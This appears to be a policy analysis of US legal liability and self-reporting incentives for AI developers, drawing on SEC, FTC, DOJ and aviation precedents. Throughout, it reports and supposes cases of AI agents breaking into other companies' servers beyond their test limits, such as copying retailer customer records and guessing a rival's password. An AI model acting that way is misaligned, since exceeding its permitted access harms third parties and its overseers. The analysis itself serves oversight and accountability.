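The developer could report voluntarily. The U.S. Code extends CIRCIA's protections to voluntary reports "in the same manner and to the same extent" as required ones, which gives the developer a good argument that nobody could use its report as evidence. Its protection from regulators is less certain, because the ban on regulatory use protects the activities of a "covered entity", and CISA hasn't finished the rule that will define that term. A developer outside the definition would have to persuade a court that the ban protects it anyway. If the retailer complained to the FTC, the agency would also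 have a source of information other than the report.

The November recommendation could fill part of this gap. The FTC could promise not to open a case based on any part of a developer's voluntary report about its own agent, including the engineer's warning. The developer would then not need to win an argument over the meaning of "lawful" or "covered entity". State attorneys general and the retailer could still sue.

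The gap in the law is therefore wider for AI developers than for the banks and power companies that the December memo emphasized.

Congress could close more of the gap by explicitly extending CIRCIA's evidence rule to developers. This would not excuse what their agents did. The retailer could not use the developer's report in court, but it could still demand the test logs and question the engineer who gave the warning.

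## How the SEC and FTC have punished companies after cyber incidents

Task force officials called agencies' standards for acting on cyber incidents outdated but did not say which standards they meant. The most likely candidates are those of the SEC and the FTC, which have brought the best-known federal civil cases against hacked companies. The SEC polices what companies tell investors about their security, while the FTC polices what they tell consumers and whether the security was good enough.

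### The SEC's four-day rule

The SEC adopted its four-day disclosure rule in July 2023, by a vote of three to two. The four days start when the company decides that an incident is material to investors, so a company that decides on a Monday must file a public report by Friday. The rule also requires companies to make that decision without unreasonable delay after they discover the incident.

The report must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the business. It can leave out technical details that would hinder the company's response. The US attorney general can delay publication, initially for up to 30 days, if publishing the report would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

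In May 2025, five banking trade groups asked the SEC to repeal the requirement. They argued that a public filing during an attack can undercut confidential work with law enforcement and give criminals another way to pressure their victims. The ransomware group AlphV had already tried this in November 2023, when it complained to the SEC that the software company MeridianLink had failed to report AlphV's attack on it. The rule had not yet taken effect.

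These are decent reasons to relax the rule for a hacked bank, but AI developers would gain little. The rule defines an incident as an unauthorized event that endangers the company's own systems or the information on them. In the retailer example, the incident happened to the retailer, so a publicly traded developer would probably have nothing to file under the four-day rule unless its agent had also compromised the developer's systems. The developer would still be barred from misleading investors about the break-in.

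### The SolarWinds case

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that companies and several government agencies used to manage their networks. Russian-backed hackers exploited it in a nearly two-year attack that SolarWinds disclosed in December 2020. In October 2023, the SEC (2023) sued the company and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, for fraud. The SEC had never gone to court over a company's allegedly deficient cybersecurity disclosures or charged a security chief in such a case, according to Paul, Weiss (2024), a law firm that filed a brief for former government officials.

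The SEC alleged that SolarWinds had praised its security in public while its own staff knew of weaknesses. For example, a 2018 presentation by an engineer, which reached Brown, called the company's remote-access setup "not very secure". The SEC also objected to SolarWinds' filings, which described cyber risks only in generic and hypothetical terms. It called the company's first report on the attack incomplete. SolarWinds had filed that report only two days after learning of the attack. The SEC sought financial penalties and an order barring Brown from serving as an officer or director of a public company.

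On July 18, 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case. He let the SEC pursue a fraud claim over a security statement on SolarWinds' website describing password and access controls that the company allegedly did not follow. He rejected the claim about the first report on the attack, finding that the SEC was relying on hindsight. He also rejected the charge that weak cybersecurity broke a law on internal accounting controls. *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds* (Downes, Friedlander and Prager, 2024) concluded that the ruling curtailed the SEC's authority to bring such accounting-control charges.

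The SEC later dropped the surviving claim too. In July 2025, the two sides told the court they had reached a settlement in principle. On November 20 they asked it to dismiss the case instead, without explaining what had changed, as McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) noted. The SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025) ended the case "with prejudice", so the agency cannot sue again over the same conduct. The SEC's public notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), attributed the decision to the agency's discretion and said the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case.

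The SEC dropped its SolarWinds case without adopting a new policy. Jones Day's *SEC Dismisses Remaining SolarWinds Claims* (2025) suggests that the dismissal may signal a "recalibrated" approach, but also advises companies that timely and accurate disclosure remains paramount. False statements are still risky, and the SEC included fraudulent disclosures about cybersecurity among the priorities of the new cyber unit it set up in February 2025.

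If the task force officials had the SolarWinds approach in mind, they were recommending something that the SEC had largely done a year earlier.

### How the FTC treats poor security

The FTC has no general rule on how well a company must protect its data. It applies the ban on deceptive and unfair practices case by case.

In the FTC's case against the Wyndham hotel group, a federal appeals court agreed in 2015 that poor security can count as an unfair practice. Hackers had broken into Wyndham's network three times in two years and obtained payment card data from more than 619,000 customers. The FTC alleged that at one hotel the user name and password for the property management system were both "micros", after the company that developed the system. A retailer with a similarly guessable password could face the same kind of claim.

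The FTC requires companies to have reasonable security, and they have to work out what this means mostly from past settlements. In 2018, another appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical testing company, because the order required a reasonable security program without specifying what the company had to do. The officials' complaint about old standards fits the FTC fairly well, since settlements from before AI-assisted attacks are a poor guide to what is reasonable now.

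FTC staff also wrote in 2022 that a company may violate the law by failing to disclose a breach if people need the information to protect themselves, even where no breach notification law applies. In 2024, the FTC accused Blackbaud, which manages donor data for charities, of an unfair practice because it took about two months to notify customers of a breach and its notice was inaccurate.

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. Instead it obtains an order, typically lasting 20 years, that requires a security program and regular outside assessments. It can seek fines if the company violates the order. Facebook, now Meta, paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating an order from 2012.

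The FTC therefore has no large fine to waive for a developer that has never been under one of its orders. Relief would spare the developer the cost of an investigation and perhaps two decades of supervision. Those burdens are real but harder to express in dollars than the $10 million fine in the report-or-hide example.

### Uber's concealed breach

The FTC began investigating Uber after a 2014 breach. An Uber engineer had posted an access key on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and an intruder used it to reach the names and license numbers of more than 100,000 drivers. On November 4, 2016, Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, testified to the FTC under oath about the company's security.

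Ten days later Sullivan learned of another breach. Two hackers had found a key in Uber's private GitHub files and copied data on 57 million riders and drivers. They demanded money, and Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty program, which normally rewards researchers for reporting flaws. Uber had the hackers sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data, and it did not tell the FTC or the people affected.

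In August 2017, the FTC announced a settlement with Uber over the first breach, unaware of the second. Uber's new chief executive disclosed the second breach in November. The FTC then withdrew the settlement and negotiated a tougher one. Uber paid the FTC nothing for either breach, but it had to report certain future incidents and could be fined if it didn't.

In October 2022, a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing the hackers' felony. The judge sentenced him to three years of probation and a $50,000 fine. Uber avoided prosecution, partly because its new managers had disclosed the breach and cooperated.

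An appeals court upheld Sullivan's conviction in March 2025, rejecting his argument that the agreements with the hackers had authorized their access after the fact. By the same logic, an AI developer could not make its agent's break-in count as authorized research by paying the retailer to approve it later.

Uber's silence also harmed another company. After Uber paid them, the same hackers broke into Lynda.com, an online training site that LinkedIn owned. An early report might have let investigators catch them first, which is the benefit the task force hopes to get from more reporting.

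### The FTC's investigation of AI companies

Andrew Ferguson was cautious about acting against AI companies before he joined the task force's leadership. As a commissioner in 2024, he dissented when the FTC penalized Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Ferguson argued that the law required proof of substantial injury and that the FTC should not punish a developer because others might misuse its tool. By the end of 2025, he was chairman and the commission had vacated the Rytr order.

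Unlike the other cases, the Hugging Face break-in involved an agent that the developer itself was running. On September 25, 2026, Ferguson said at a Reuters event that companies use human-sounding language about AI agents to escape responsibility for them. He argued that nobody would ask what to do about a tool that did what someone told it to. *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026) likewise reported that he held human operators accountable. Ferguson thought existing law should be tried before anyone wrote new law.

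The warning accompanied an FTC inquiry into dangers that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies might pose to consumers. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the inquiry on September 30, the day after the companies signed the Accord, according to SecurityWeek's *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026). The FTC had begun it in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The inquiry also covered the model tester METR, Zweifel-Keegan wrote. Eastland cited no document for the FTC threat she mentioned in November, but this inquiry fits her description and timing.

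On October 14, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, subpoenas used to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. Each was more than 50 pages long, according to a person familiar with them cited in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The FTC requested documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. It also planned to make top executives testify.

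The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is considering a deception case, which would fit Ferguson's reading of the law. Most of the known break-ins exposed no consumer data, so the FTC would struggle to prove the substantial injury that he demanded in the Rytr case. Deception would be easier to prove, because the FTC could compare a company's promises about its testing with the records.

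Four weeks after the subpoenas, the task force that Ferguson helps lead recommended easing liability. No official has said publicly whether the relief should cover incidents already under investigation. If it does, Ferguson's agency would have to narrow or drop its own inquiry. Otherwise, OpenAI and Anthropic would get relief only for later incidents and would still face a case over those they had already disclosed.

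Neither the FTC nor the SEC appears to have published a policy that carries out the recommendation. The FTC continued to bring ordinary data-security cases under Ferguson. In December 2025 it acted against Illuminate Education, a school software company, over a breach that exposed the data of about 10 million students. The FTC alleged that Illuminate had waited nearly two years to notify some school districts.

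### Whether these cases discouraged candor

The most developed version of the chilling-effect argument comes from the SolarWinds case. More than 20 former senior officials, represented by Paul, Weiss, told the court that companies help the government most when they share information quickly, before they know all the facts. A company's lawyers may delay a preliminary warning to the FBI if the SEC can later treat it as something the company should have told investors. Axios' *Chamber of Commerce, security executives file amicus briefs for SolarWinds* (2024) found the same concern in many of the amicus briefs.

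In a brief, Chief Information Security Officers and Cybersecurity Organizations (2024), a group of more than 50 signers, added that the case could discourage candor inside companies. The SEC had built much of its complaint from employees' messages and presentations about weaknesses. Security staff have to write about weaknesses to get them fixed, and the group argued that they "should not have to consult lawyers before sending an email" (quoted in Cooley's *Fatal Flaws in SEC's Amended Complaint Against SolarWinds*).

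The signers had an interest in the outcome, since the SEC's theory threatened security chiefs personally, and they predicted a chilling effect without measuring one. But their prediction is reasonable, because the SEC had challenged a report that SolarWinds filed two days after learning of the attack, and other companies may respond by waiting longer or writing less. Under the SEC's theory, a publicly traded company that published an early account of a break-in, as Anthropic did in July, might have faced a fraud claim over any errors in it.

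The agencies mostly punished companies for hiding or misrepresenting incidents, and seldom for reporting them. Uber and Sullivan are the clearest example. In October 2024, the SEC also fined four technology companies for misleading descriptions of intrusions linked to the SolarWinds attack. Unisys, which paid the most at $4 million, had described its cyber risks as hypothetical although it knew intruders had already taken gigabytes of its data. Even in the SEC's case against SolarWinds, the only claim that survived the judge's ruling concerned a statement the company had posted on its website years before it disclosed the attack.

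Cases like these should encourage reporting, and relief that also excused false statements and concealment would undo that effect.

The reply works less well for ordinary FTC security cases, such as those against Wyndham and Drizly, where the main alleged failing was weak security. Drizly, an alcohol delivery company, notified its customers of a breach in 2020. The FTC later imposed an order on the company and its chief executive, partly because the company had ignored warnings from an earlier incident. State laws required Drizly to notify its customers, but a developer whose agent entered a server without taking personal data can usually choose whether to disclose the incident. That developer may conclude from Drizly's case that disclosure invites scrutiny of everything it did beforehand.

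The AI investigation supports the officials better than the older cases do. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins in July, and by October they were answering 50-page subpoenas. They are also two of the largest developers, with some of the most serious known incidents, so the FTC might have investigated them anyway. But a smaller developer with an undisclosed break-in could easily decide that not reporting it was safer.

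### Four ways to ease enforcement

An agency that wanted to follow the recommendation could use any of four tools, none of which requires Congress.

| Tool | How fast it works | Whom it binds | What a later administration could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy statement | Days or weeks | Agency staff in practice, but not courts | Withdraw it at any time |
| No-action letter | Weeks or months | Usually only the staff, and only toward the company addressed | Withdraw it, though rarely to punish past reliance |
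| Lower penalties for self-reporting | In the next settlement | The agency and the company that settles | Change the discount, but not easily reopen a settled case |
| Rule change | Usually a year or more | The agency and every company the rule covers | Reverse it through another formal rulemaking |

A policy statement is the quickest way to reach many companies. The law lets agencies publish one without first asking for public comment. At the FTC, the full commission would have to vote, but Ferguson can probably get a majority, because Trump removed its two Democratic members in March 2025.

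The Department of Health and Human Services used this tool during the COVID-19 pandemic. In March 2020 it announced that it would not penalize doctors who in good faith saw patients over ordinary video apps that fell short of federal privacy rules. The policy ended in May 2023, and doctors then had 90 days to comply. An agency could likewise say in advance how it would treat a break-in that a developer discovers in month 11 and reports in month 13.

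A company that relied on such a statement would have a good fairness argument if new officials brought a case against it, but courts rarely hold the government to informal promises. The risk can also outlast the usual five-year deadline for seeking penalties, because generally no fixed deadline applies when the FTC seeks only an order governing a company's future conduct.

An agency's staff can issue a no-action letter telling a company that they will not recommend enforcement action on the facts it has described. The SEC issues such letters routinely, and the FTC gives similar advisory opinions. They suit a company that wants to know whether a plan is legal, but are a poor fit for a developer with a past break-in. The developer would have to describe the break-in before it knew whether the staff would recommend action, and the agencies usually publish their replies. The FTC also generally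 declines to advise on conduct it is already investigating.

In June 2021 the SEC's staff got around part of this problem by making the offer first. They wrote to companies that the SolarWinds attack had probably affected, asking for information about it. If a company responded and met the staff's conditions, the staff would not recommend enforcement action over its earlier failure to disclose the compromise. This conditional relief was much like what the task force now wants. But the letters also asked about other breaches since October 2019, which the relief did not cover. A company that answered could therefore gain protection for the SolarWinds compromise but risk enforcement over the other breaches it reported. An agency that wants reports from AI developers should avoid asking about incidents that its offer of relief does not cover.

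The SEC already gives credit for self-reporting when it sets penalties, under criteria it published in 2001. In June 2024, it fined the printing company R.R. Donnelley about $2.1 million over its response to a cyberattack, and cited the company's early report to SEC staff as a reason for leniency. Companies cannot tell from such cases how much self-reporting reduced the penalty, so the credit does little to persuade them to report.

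The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offers a more predictable discount on fines. Under a policy dating from 1995, a company that finds its own violation through regular audits, reports it within 21 days and fixes it promptly can avoid the whole punitive part of the fine. The EPA still recovers any money that the company saved by breaking the law. If the company meets the other conditions but did not find the violation through regular audits, the EPA reduces the punitive part by 75%.

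In the report-or-hide example, a 75% discount would be slightly too small to persuade the company to report. The EPA's policy gives the larger reward to companies that were already looking for problems, an incentive AI companies need given the late discoveries at OpenAI and Anthropic. The policy has also survived several changes of administration, which shows that an agency policy can last if successive officials find it useful.

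The FTC could not simply copy the EPA's approach, because the FTC has so few fines for first violations to discount. It could instead offer a shorter order, or promise to close an investigation if the developer repaired the harm. A signed settlement protects a company better than a policy statement does, but a company can get one only after the agency has opened a case.

A rule change would last longest, since new officials would have to propose a reversal, take comments and justify it, but the same procedure would make the change slow. The SEC took 16 months to turn its proposal for a four-day disclosure deadline into a rule, longer than the 12 months the task force had in mind. The SEC (2026) had to start with a formal proposal even to rescind its rule on shareholder proposals. It can move faster by granting a temporary exemption, as it did in March 2020 when it gave companies disrupted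 by the pandemic 45 extra days for some filings. The FTC has no general data-security rule to relax, and the special procedure for writing a new one could take years.

None of these tools would bind a state or a private plaintiff. On the day the FTC sent its subpoenas, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws for allegedly misleading users about its chatbot's safety, Curi reported. That lawsuit was not about hacking, but states can use the same kind of law against a developer that misrepresents its testing.

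States and private plaintiffs have also collected much of the money after earlier breaches. Uber paid the states and the District of Columbia $148 million over the breach it concealed. Blackbaud paid the SEC $3 million and a large group of states $49.5 million, while its settlement with the FTC imposed an order but no fine. SolarWinds agreed to pay its investors $26 million in 2022, a year before the SEC brought the case it eventually dropped.

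## The Justice Department's guidance and other steps in December 2026

Unlike the SEC and the FTC, the Justice Department can prosecute companies as well as sue them. On December 3, 2026, three weeks after the task force's recommendation, the Department of Justice (2026) published guidance on how its prosecutors will assess companies that develop, deploy or use AI. Attorney General Todd Blanche issued it as a nine-page memo in coordination with the department's own AI task force.

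The guidance covers compliance programs, which are the rules, staff and controls a company uses to prevent and catch lawbreaking. Prosecutors consider these programs when they decide whether to charge a company and what settlement to offer. Under the Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), which the new memo supplements, they assess the program as it stood both at the time of the offense and at the time of the charging decision, so a company can still earn credit by improving its controls after an incident.

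The department said it does not want to be a "general regulator" of AI, according to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026). The memo creates no new legal duties and does not require any particular technology, test or record-keeping method.

### What prosecutors will ask

Using AI does not change what counts as a crime. A company is not criminally liable just because its AI system behaves unexpectedly, but it cannot escape liability by handing a task to AI. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI*, explains that prosecutors must still show that responsible people took part with the state of mind the offense requires. That usually means they knew what was happening, though for some offenses willful blindness (deliberately avoiding the truth) is enough.

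A charge in the retailer example therefore still looks unlikely unless employees saw the intrusion and let it continue. Willful blindness might also cover managers who told staff not to look at the logs.

Prosecutors can also find a company's controls inadequate without concluding that anyone meant to break the law. Inadequate controls can themselves be an offense under only a few laws, such as the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires banks to run programs against money laundering.

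Prosecutors assessing agent controls will ask what the company allowed the AI to do, who was responsible for overseeing it, and whether the controls were a reasonable response to the risks. Technical permissions and an instruction to "follow the law" are not enough to show that a program works. The developer in the retailer example probably could not defend its controls by saying it had told the agent to stay inside the test, since prosecutors would want to know who was supposed to check the internet connection.

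On monitoring, they will ask whether the company's records allow "a reliable account" of what people instructed, decided and were warned about, and of what the AI system did. Suggested questions include whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across systems, including other companies' systems, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins.

Blanche singled out zero data retention, under which an AI model's provider does not store a customer's prompts or the model's answers. Prosecutors are to ask whether a company's choice to use it was reasonable given the risks, and whether the company kept other evidence. This matters most for businesses that use someone else's model. If an airline's AI agent guessed the password to a rival's booking system with zero data retention in place, the developer might have no record of the airline's instructions,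 and the airline might not have kept one. But companies often choose zero data retention to protect confidential information, so prosecutors will have to weigh that legitimate concern against the need for evidence.

The guidance encourages independent testing but does not require it. Stephen Weiss, who co-chairs the department's AI task force, said the public is better protected when companies "scope agent authority, monitor impact in real time, and welcome independent testing". A company that refuses outside testing may struggle to convince prosecutors that its controls worked.

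Companies should also be ready to explain how their managers learn of incidents and respond to them. According to the memo, as quoted by Smalley, detecting a problem early enough to fix and report it "can strongly support" a finding that the compliance program was working. Prosecutors may credit a program that received adequate attention and resources even if it failed to prevent the misconduct. This is useful to a developer with a good program, but the program is only one factor in a charging decision and doesn't guarantee leniency.

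The memo also calls the Accord informative. The six companies that signed it could find prosecutors measuring their controls against promises they made voluntarily.

### The policy on self-disclosure

The department makes a much firmer promise in a separate policy from March 2026, its first on corporate crime to cover the whole department. Blanche, then deputy attorney general, said the policy would create incentives "for companies to come forward", according to Simpson Thacher's *DOJ’s Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) noted that until then, a company might not have known which office's policy applied to its disclosure, and the results seemed to vary by office. The policy now applies to all 93 US attorneys' offices and every division except Antitrust, which has its own leniency program, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Releases First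 Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*.

A company can avoid prosecution if it meets four conditions, which Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* lists:

- It discloses the misconduct voluntarily.
- It cooperates fully with the investigation.
- It fixes the problem promptly, which includes finding the root cause and disciplining those responsible.
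- There are no aggravating circumstances, such as particularly severe harm or a recent history of similar offenses.

The company still has to compensate victims and give up any profit from the crime.

A company that comes forward but narrowly misses these conditions gets a smaller reward. Companies usually miss them because the department already knew about the misconduct, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The department offers such a company a non-prosecution agreement, under which it files no charges as long as the company keeps to the terms. The company also gets a substantial cut in its fine and does not have to pay for an outside monitor.

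The Criminal Division's May 2025 policy, which the March policy replaced, set the cut for these near misses at 75% off the bottom of the federal sentencing guidelines range. Other companies that cooperated could get at most 50%. The two policies are similar in many respects, so these percentages are a reasonable guide to the most a company can expect now.

### Reporting in a week or after three months

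Suppose two developers each have an AI agent that accidentally gets into the same retailer's server, and in both cases an engineer notices and lets it run to see how far it will get. Federal law can hold a company responsible for a crime that an employee commits on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Assume that prosecutors could prove such a crime here. If no employee had known about the intrusion, there would probably be no crime for the Justice Department to forgive.

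On a Monday, the first developer's managers learn what happened. Within a week they have told the Justice Department and the retailer, secured the logs and cut the test machines off from the internet. If they keep cooperating and pay for the retailer's losses, the developer should avoid prosecution, unless prosecutors consider the copying of 50,000 customer records severe enough to be an aggravating circumstance.

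The second developer's managers learn of the intrusion just as quickly but wait three months to report it. The Criminal Division's policy required disclosure "within a reasonably prompt time" after the company became aware of the misconduct, but set no fixed number of days. The company had to prove that it had been prompt enough. A developer that spent the three months establishing what its agent had done might persuade prosecutors of this, but it would be taking a considerable risk. If the retailer discovered the intrusion in the second month and called the FBI, the developer's report would come too late to count as voluntary, and the best it could expect would be a non-prosecution agreement.

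Emails showing that executives had waited in the hope that nobody would notice would further weaken the developer's case for near-miss treatment, which is meant for companies that tried to come forward. The delay could also hurt the developer under the December guidance, particularly if it had let its systems overwrite the logs.

The table shows how much this might matter if the guidelines' range for the offense started at $8 million, an invented figure.

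| What the developer does | Likely result | Lowest likely fine |
|---|---|---|
| Reports within a week and meets all four conditions | No prosecution | None, but it compensates the retailer |
| Reports in good faith after the FBI already knows | Non-prosecution agreement | $2 million |
| Stays silent until caught, then cooperates | Up to prosecutors | $4 million |
| Stays silent until caught and does not cooperate | Probably charges | $8 million |

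A developer that took three months to notice the intrusion could also still qualify for the full reward if it then reported within days, since the reporting period starts when the company becomes aware. The December guidance partly offsets this leniency toward poor monitoring, because prosecutors will ask why the company missed the intrusion for so long.

The self-disclosure policy covers only criminal matters, and the memo includes a reminder that the department can also bring civil cases under the False Claims Act. That law applies to companies that cheat the government, for example by lying about the security of a service they sell to it. The government can recover three times its losses. A court may reduce this to double if the company hands over everything it knows within 30 days of learning of the violation and meets other conditions. If the two developers had made false security promises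 to a federal customer, the first could qualify for the reduction, but the second would have missed the deadline by two months.

Avoiding prosecution would not protect either developer from other claims. It could even help the retailer sue, because the department publishes its decisions not to prosecute companies under the policy.

### Whether the guidance carries out the November recommendation

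The guidance is consistent with the recommendation but does not implement it. The department's announcement does not mention the recommendation or a 12-month period. The officials asked agencies to limit regulatory liability, while the guidance mostly explains how prosecutors will use their existing powers in criminal cases. It also applies to any crime involving AI, from fraud to price-fixing, not just cyber incidents.

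The self-disclosure policy comes closer to what the officials wanted, because it offers conditional relief. But the department adopted it eight months before the task force met in November, and it covers the type of liability an AI developer is least likely to face after an accident. The policy also does not bind the FTC.

The guidance conflicts with the recommendation in one respect because, like the voluntary practices from October, it encourages companies to keep detailed records that regulators and plaintiffs could later use against them. Without some protection for the records, a developer's lawyers may advise it to write less down, although the guidance gives them a reason not to cut the records too far.

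The tone was also firmer than in November. Blanche said the department would "continue investigating and prosecuting SI misconduct", using the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward put more weight on predictability, which is probably the main benefit for companies. Developers now have a better idea of what prosecutors will ask, though the answers will depend on the case.

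The guidance changes how the Justice Department evaluates companies. It does not raise the threshold for opening a cyber case, which the officials' complaint about outdated standards seemed to call for. The White House memo that followed on December 7 is more likely to provide that kind of relief. The department could respond to the memo by explaining how prosecutors will treat a developer that voluntarily reports a break-in by its own agent.

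### The Accord's first deadlines

Also on December 3, the task force's leaders met representatives of the six companies that signed the Accord and agreed on dates for carrying it out. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments the White House published that evening.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
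| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

None of these commitments concerns incident reporting, although the same officials had told companies eight weeks earlier to disclose incidents immediately. Michael may be handling the subject separately through the reporting system he is building. The companies left the December meeting with a date for hiring auditors, but no date for using that system had been published.

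The commitments are also fairly loose. The auditor must be hired by the end of December, but no date is set for finishing an audit. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that a company faces no clear penalty for missing a deadline, and that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the new controls are supposed to monitor.

Even so, the commitments could bring more incidents to light. Anthropic found three break-ins within a day of starting to search its records in July, and a permanent team might find such cases sooner. Once the board committee receives a report of an intrusion, the company can hardly tell prosecutors that its leaders did not know, and it has to disclose the intrusion promptly to get the full benefit of the self-disclosure policy. An auditor who discovers an unreported break-in would presumably tell the company, since none of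 the published commitments requires the auditor to tell the government.

According to Faisal, the task force and the companies will now communicate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI developers. Telling the forum may not be enough for a developer that wants to avoid prosecution, because the self-disclosure policy rewards companies that disclose to the Justice Department.

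## What aviation shows about protecting those who report

The Justice Department's self-disclosure policy requires a company to report its own misconduct to the same prosecutors who could charge it. American pilots, by contrast, have been able since 1976 to report their mistakes to the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator then waives the penalty if the pilot meets certain conditions.

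According to NASA, its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) now receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. The regulator's leniency is one reason people report, but perhaps not the main one.

### Two programs that pilots did not trust

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes safety rules for US aviation and punishes people who break them. From 1968 to 1971, it ran a program that collected reports of near midair collisions and offered a form of immunity. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) says that reports fell dramatically when the FAA withdrew the immunity, and that the program ended because too few came in to be useful. Some participants also believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out their data.

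The drop in reports fits the task force's argument, but the evidence is thin. Eisenbraun gives no counts and relies on testimony from a 1979 congressional hearing, where aviation groups were trying to keep a later immunity. The Civil Aeronautics Board, a federal agency involved in the program, gave a different reason for ending it. After three years, it thought more reports would only repeat information it already had.

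On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in northern Virginia, killing 92 people. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and barely missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but nobody told the other airlines, according to *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*.

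In the spring of 1975, the FAA started a program that offered to waive discipline for people who promptly reported incidents, except in cases such as accidents, crimes and gross negligence. Few people reported anything. Reynard, who directed the NASA system that replaced the program, explained in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that many were reluctant to describe their own errors to an authority that could punish them. When NASA took over in April 1976, the number of reports rose about tenfold, according to Eisenbraun.

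The FAA offered a waiver both before and after the change, so leniency alone cannot explain the increase. NASA's independence probably explains much of it, but NASA also promised to keep reporters' names from the FAA, and groups representing pilots and controllers agreed to recommend the system to their members.

As described so far, the task force's recommendation looks more like the FAA's 1975 program than the NASA system, because it relies on enforcement agencies promising to be lenient with those who report.

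### What happens to a pilot's report

Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction, descends to the wrong altitude and passes too close to another aircraft, but nobody gets hurt. The pilot can report this to NASA, and so can the controller or the other crew. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), which sets out the current policy, also invites reports from flight attendants, mechanics, dispatchers and "any other person". A report goes through these steps:

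1. The pilot sends NASA a form describing what happened. A detachable strip carries the pilot's name and contact details.
2. NASA's staff check whether the report involves an accident or a crime. They send accident reports to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, and crime reports to the Justice Department. In both cases the pilot's name stays attached.
3. An analyst with experience in aviation studies the report and may phone the pilot with questions.
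4. The analyst removes the strip and returns it with a date stamp, so the pilot can prove when the report arrived. The analyst also deletes the names of other people and companies, and anything that identifies the aircraft.
5. The remaining text goes into a database that researchers can search. If it reveals an urgent hazard, NASA sends out an alert.

In its first four years or so, the system handled more than 17,000 reports without a single breach of confidentiality, according to Eisenbraun.

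The pilot gets two kinds of protection. First, an FAA regulation forbids the agency to use the report, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement case, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. But the FAA may learn of the mistake another way, perhaps from radar or the other crew. It can then investigate and record a violation. The second protection is that it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's license if the case meets four conditions, which NASA summarizes:

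- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve an accident or a crime, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot guilty of another violation in the previous five years.
- The pilot filed the report within 10 days.

The 10 days can also start when the pilot "became aware or should have been aware" of the violation, according to slides NASA (2021) prepared for a cybersecurity audience. Similar wording would be useful for AI incidents, because a company could not postpone its deadline by leaving its logs unread. Anthropic's report to the Philadelphia police would have met a 10-day deadline counted from discovery, but an agency could still have refused relief if it decided Anthropic should have noticed the false tip sooner.

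### The 1979 dispute over the waiver

In 1979, FAA Administrator Langhorne Bond tried to abolish the waiver while keeping reporters' names confidential. "Freedom from self-incrimination is one thing and freedom from accountability is quite another," he said. Bond complained that the waiver had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the FAA completed 324. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation.

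Congressman John Burton, who chaired the subcommittee overseeing the FAA, disputed the figures. He found that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not check with NASA within 45 days, and that another 40% involved faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures. If Burton was right, the waiver itself blocked fewer than 40 cases in two years.

The two sides compromised. One report had protected everyone involved in an incident, but since July 1979 the waiver has covered only people who file their own reports. The compromise also excluded people with earlier violations and let the FAA finish its investigation after someone reported the incident.

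Reporting kept growing under the narrower waiver. According to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, the annual total rose from about 3,000 reports at the start to 32,000 by about 1997. This suggests that agencies could attach strict conditions to liability relief for cyber incidents without losing most of the reports, although growth in air traffic must have contributed to the increase.

About 42% of reports have nothing to do with rule violations, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, so many people file without needing the waiver of penalties. Reynard thought a reporting system might succeed without that waiver, but he considered the ban on using reports as evidence essential.

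### Why more reports do not prove more safety

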